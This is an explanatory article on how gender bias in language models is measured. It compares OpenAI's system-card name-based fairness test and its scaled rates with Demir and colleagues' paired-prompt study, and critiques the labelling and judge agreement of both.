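OpenAI's later system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, include a test based on that study. A user gives a name, such as Brian or Ashley, and then makes a request, such as "Write a fairytale". GPT-4o rates whether differences between the answers reflect harmful stereotypes. OpenAI selected more than 600 prompts that had produced high rates of bias in GPT-4o-mini. It considers them ten times as hard as normal use, so it divides the result by ten to estimate the difference in biased answers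 between male and female names. The table shows the rates OpenAI reported in GPT-5.5's 2026 system card and the rates before this division.

| Model | Estimate for normal use | Result on the test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1.28% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.00% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.88% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.12% | 11.2% |

OpenAI considers GPT-5.5 to be level with GPT-5.1 and within the margin of error of the other two, so the figures show no clear trend. The estimates for normal use also depend heavily on the factor of ten. If the prompts were only five times as hard, GPT-5.5's rate would be 2.24%. OpenAI ran the same test on GPT-5.6 and presented the results in a chart. Both cards compare only male and female names, although the original study also covered race. Neither card sets a rate at which a model would fail.

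OpenAI's rater grades differences between answers. Demir and colleagues' judges each see only one answer and have to imagine how the model would have treated the other person. They could give full marks to two answers that contradict each other, as long as each looks fair by itself.

OpenAI applies the same question about stereotypes to every task. Demir and colleagues criticise it for not specifying when a difference is justified. Looking only for harmful stereotypes avoids penalising a model for mentioning cervical screening to women, but it could miss a woman getting worse advice about her knee than a man would, if nothing in the answer resembles a stereotype.

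### Who decides which differences matter

Demir and colleagues developed their labelling policy with domain experts, but language models applied it. Kimi K2.5 created the pairs, and GPT-5.6 Sol checked and labelled them. The policy treats positively framed requests as invariant by default. To label a pair dependent, the labeller must name the content that should differ, and it labels unclear cases agnostic. Demir and colleagues report no comparison between these labels and human judgements.

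The three judging models all gave an answer the same score in 65% to 81% of cases, but most scores were near the top of the scale, where agreement by chance is likely. After correction for chance, their agreement was only 0.26 to 0.39 out of 1. Averaging over many answers reduces random errors in the scores, but it can't correct a wrong label.

Some labels are debatable. Demir and colleagues treat gift recommendations as agnostic, but scored the Disneyland question as one where a child's gender should make no difference. In another invariant pair, a man and a woman ask for an explanation of fixed-rate and variable-rate mortgages. One of their trained models told only the woman that fixed rates were a "safer choice", because women have lower average incomes and more career interruptions. She had said nothing about her income or career, so the model applied a group average to an individual,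 which the Supreme Court rejected for pension contributions in *Manhart*. Someone could still defend the averages as relevant information.

Demir and colleagues call their labels contestable and plan to release the pairs without the scoring rubrics, to avoid presenting their judgements as ground truth. The answers to the difference-awareness questions they used are contestable too. Of the 1,819 questions, 848 concern affirmative action in employment, where the "correct" answer depends on when someone thinks unequal treatment is justified. An auditor with a different view of affirmative action could count some of the same answers as discrimination.
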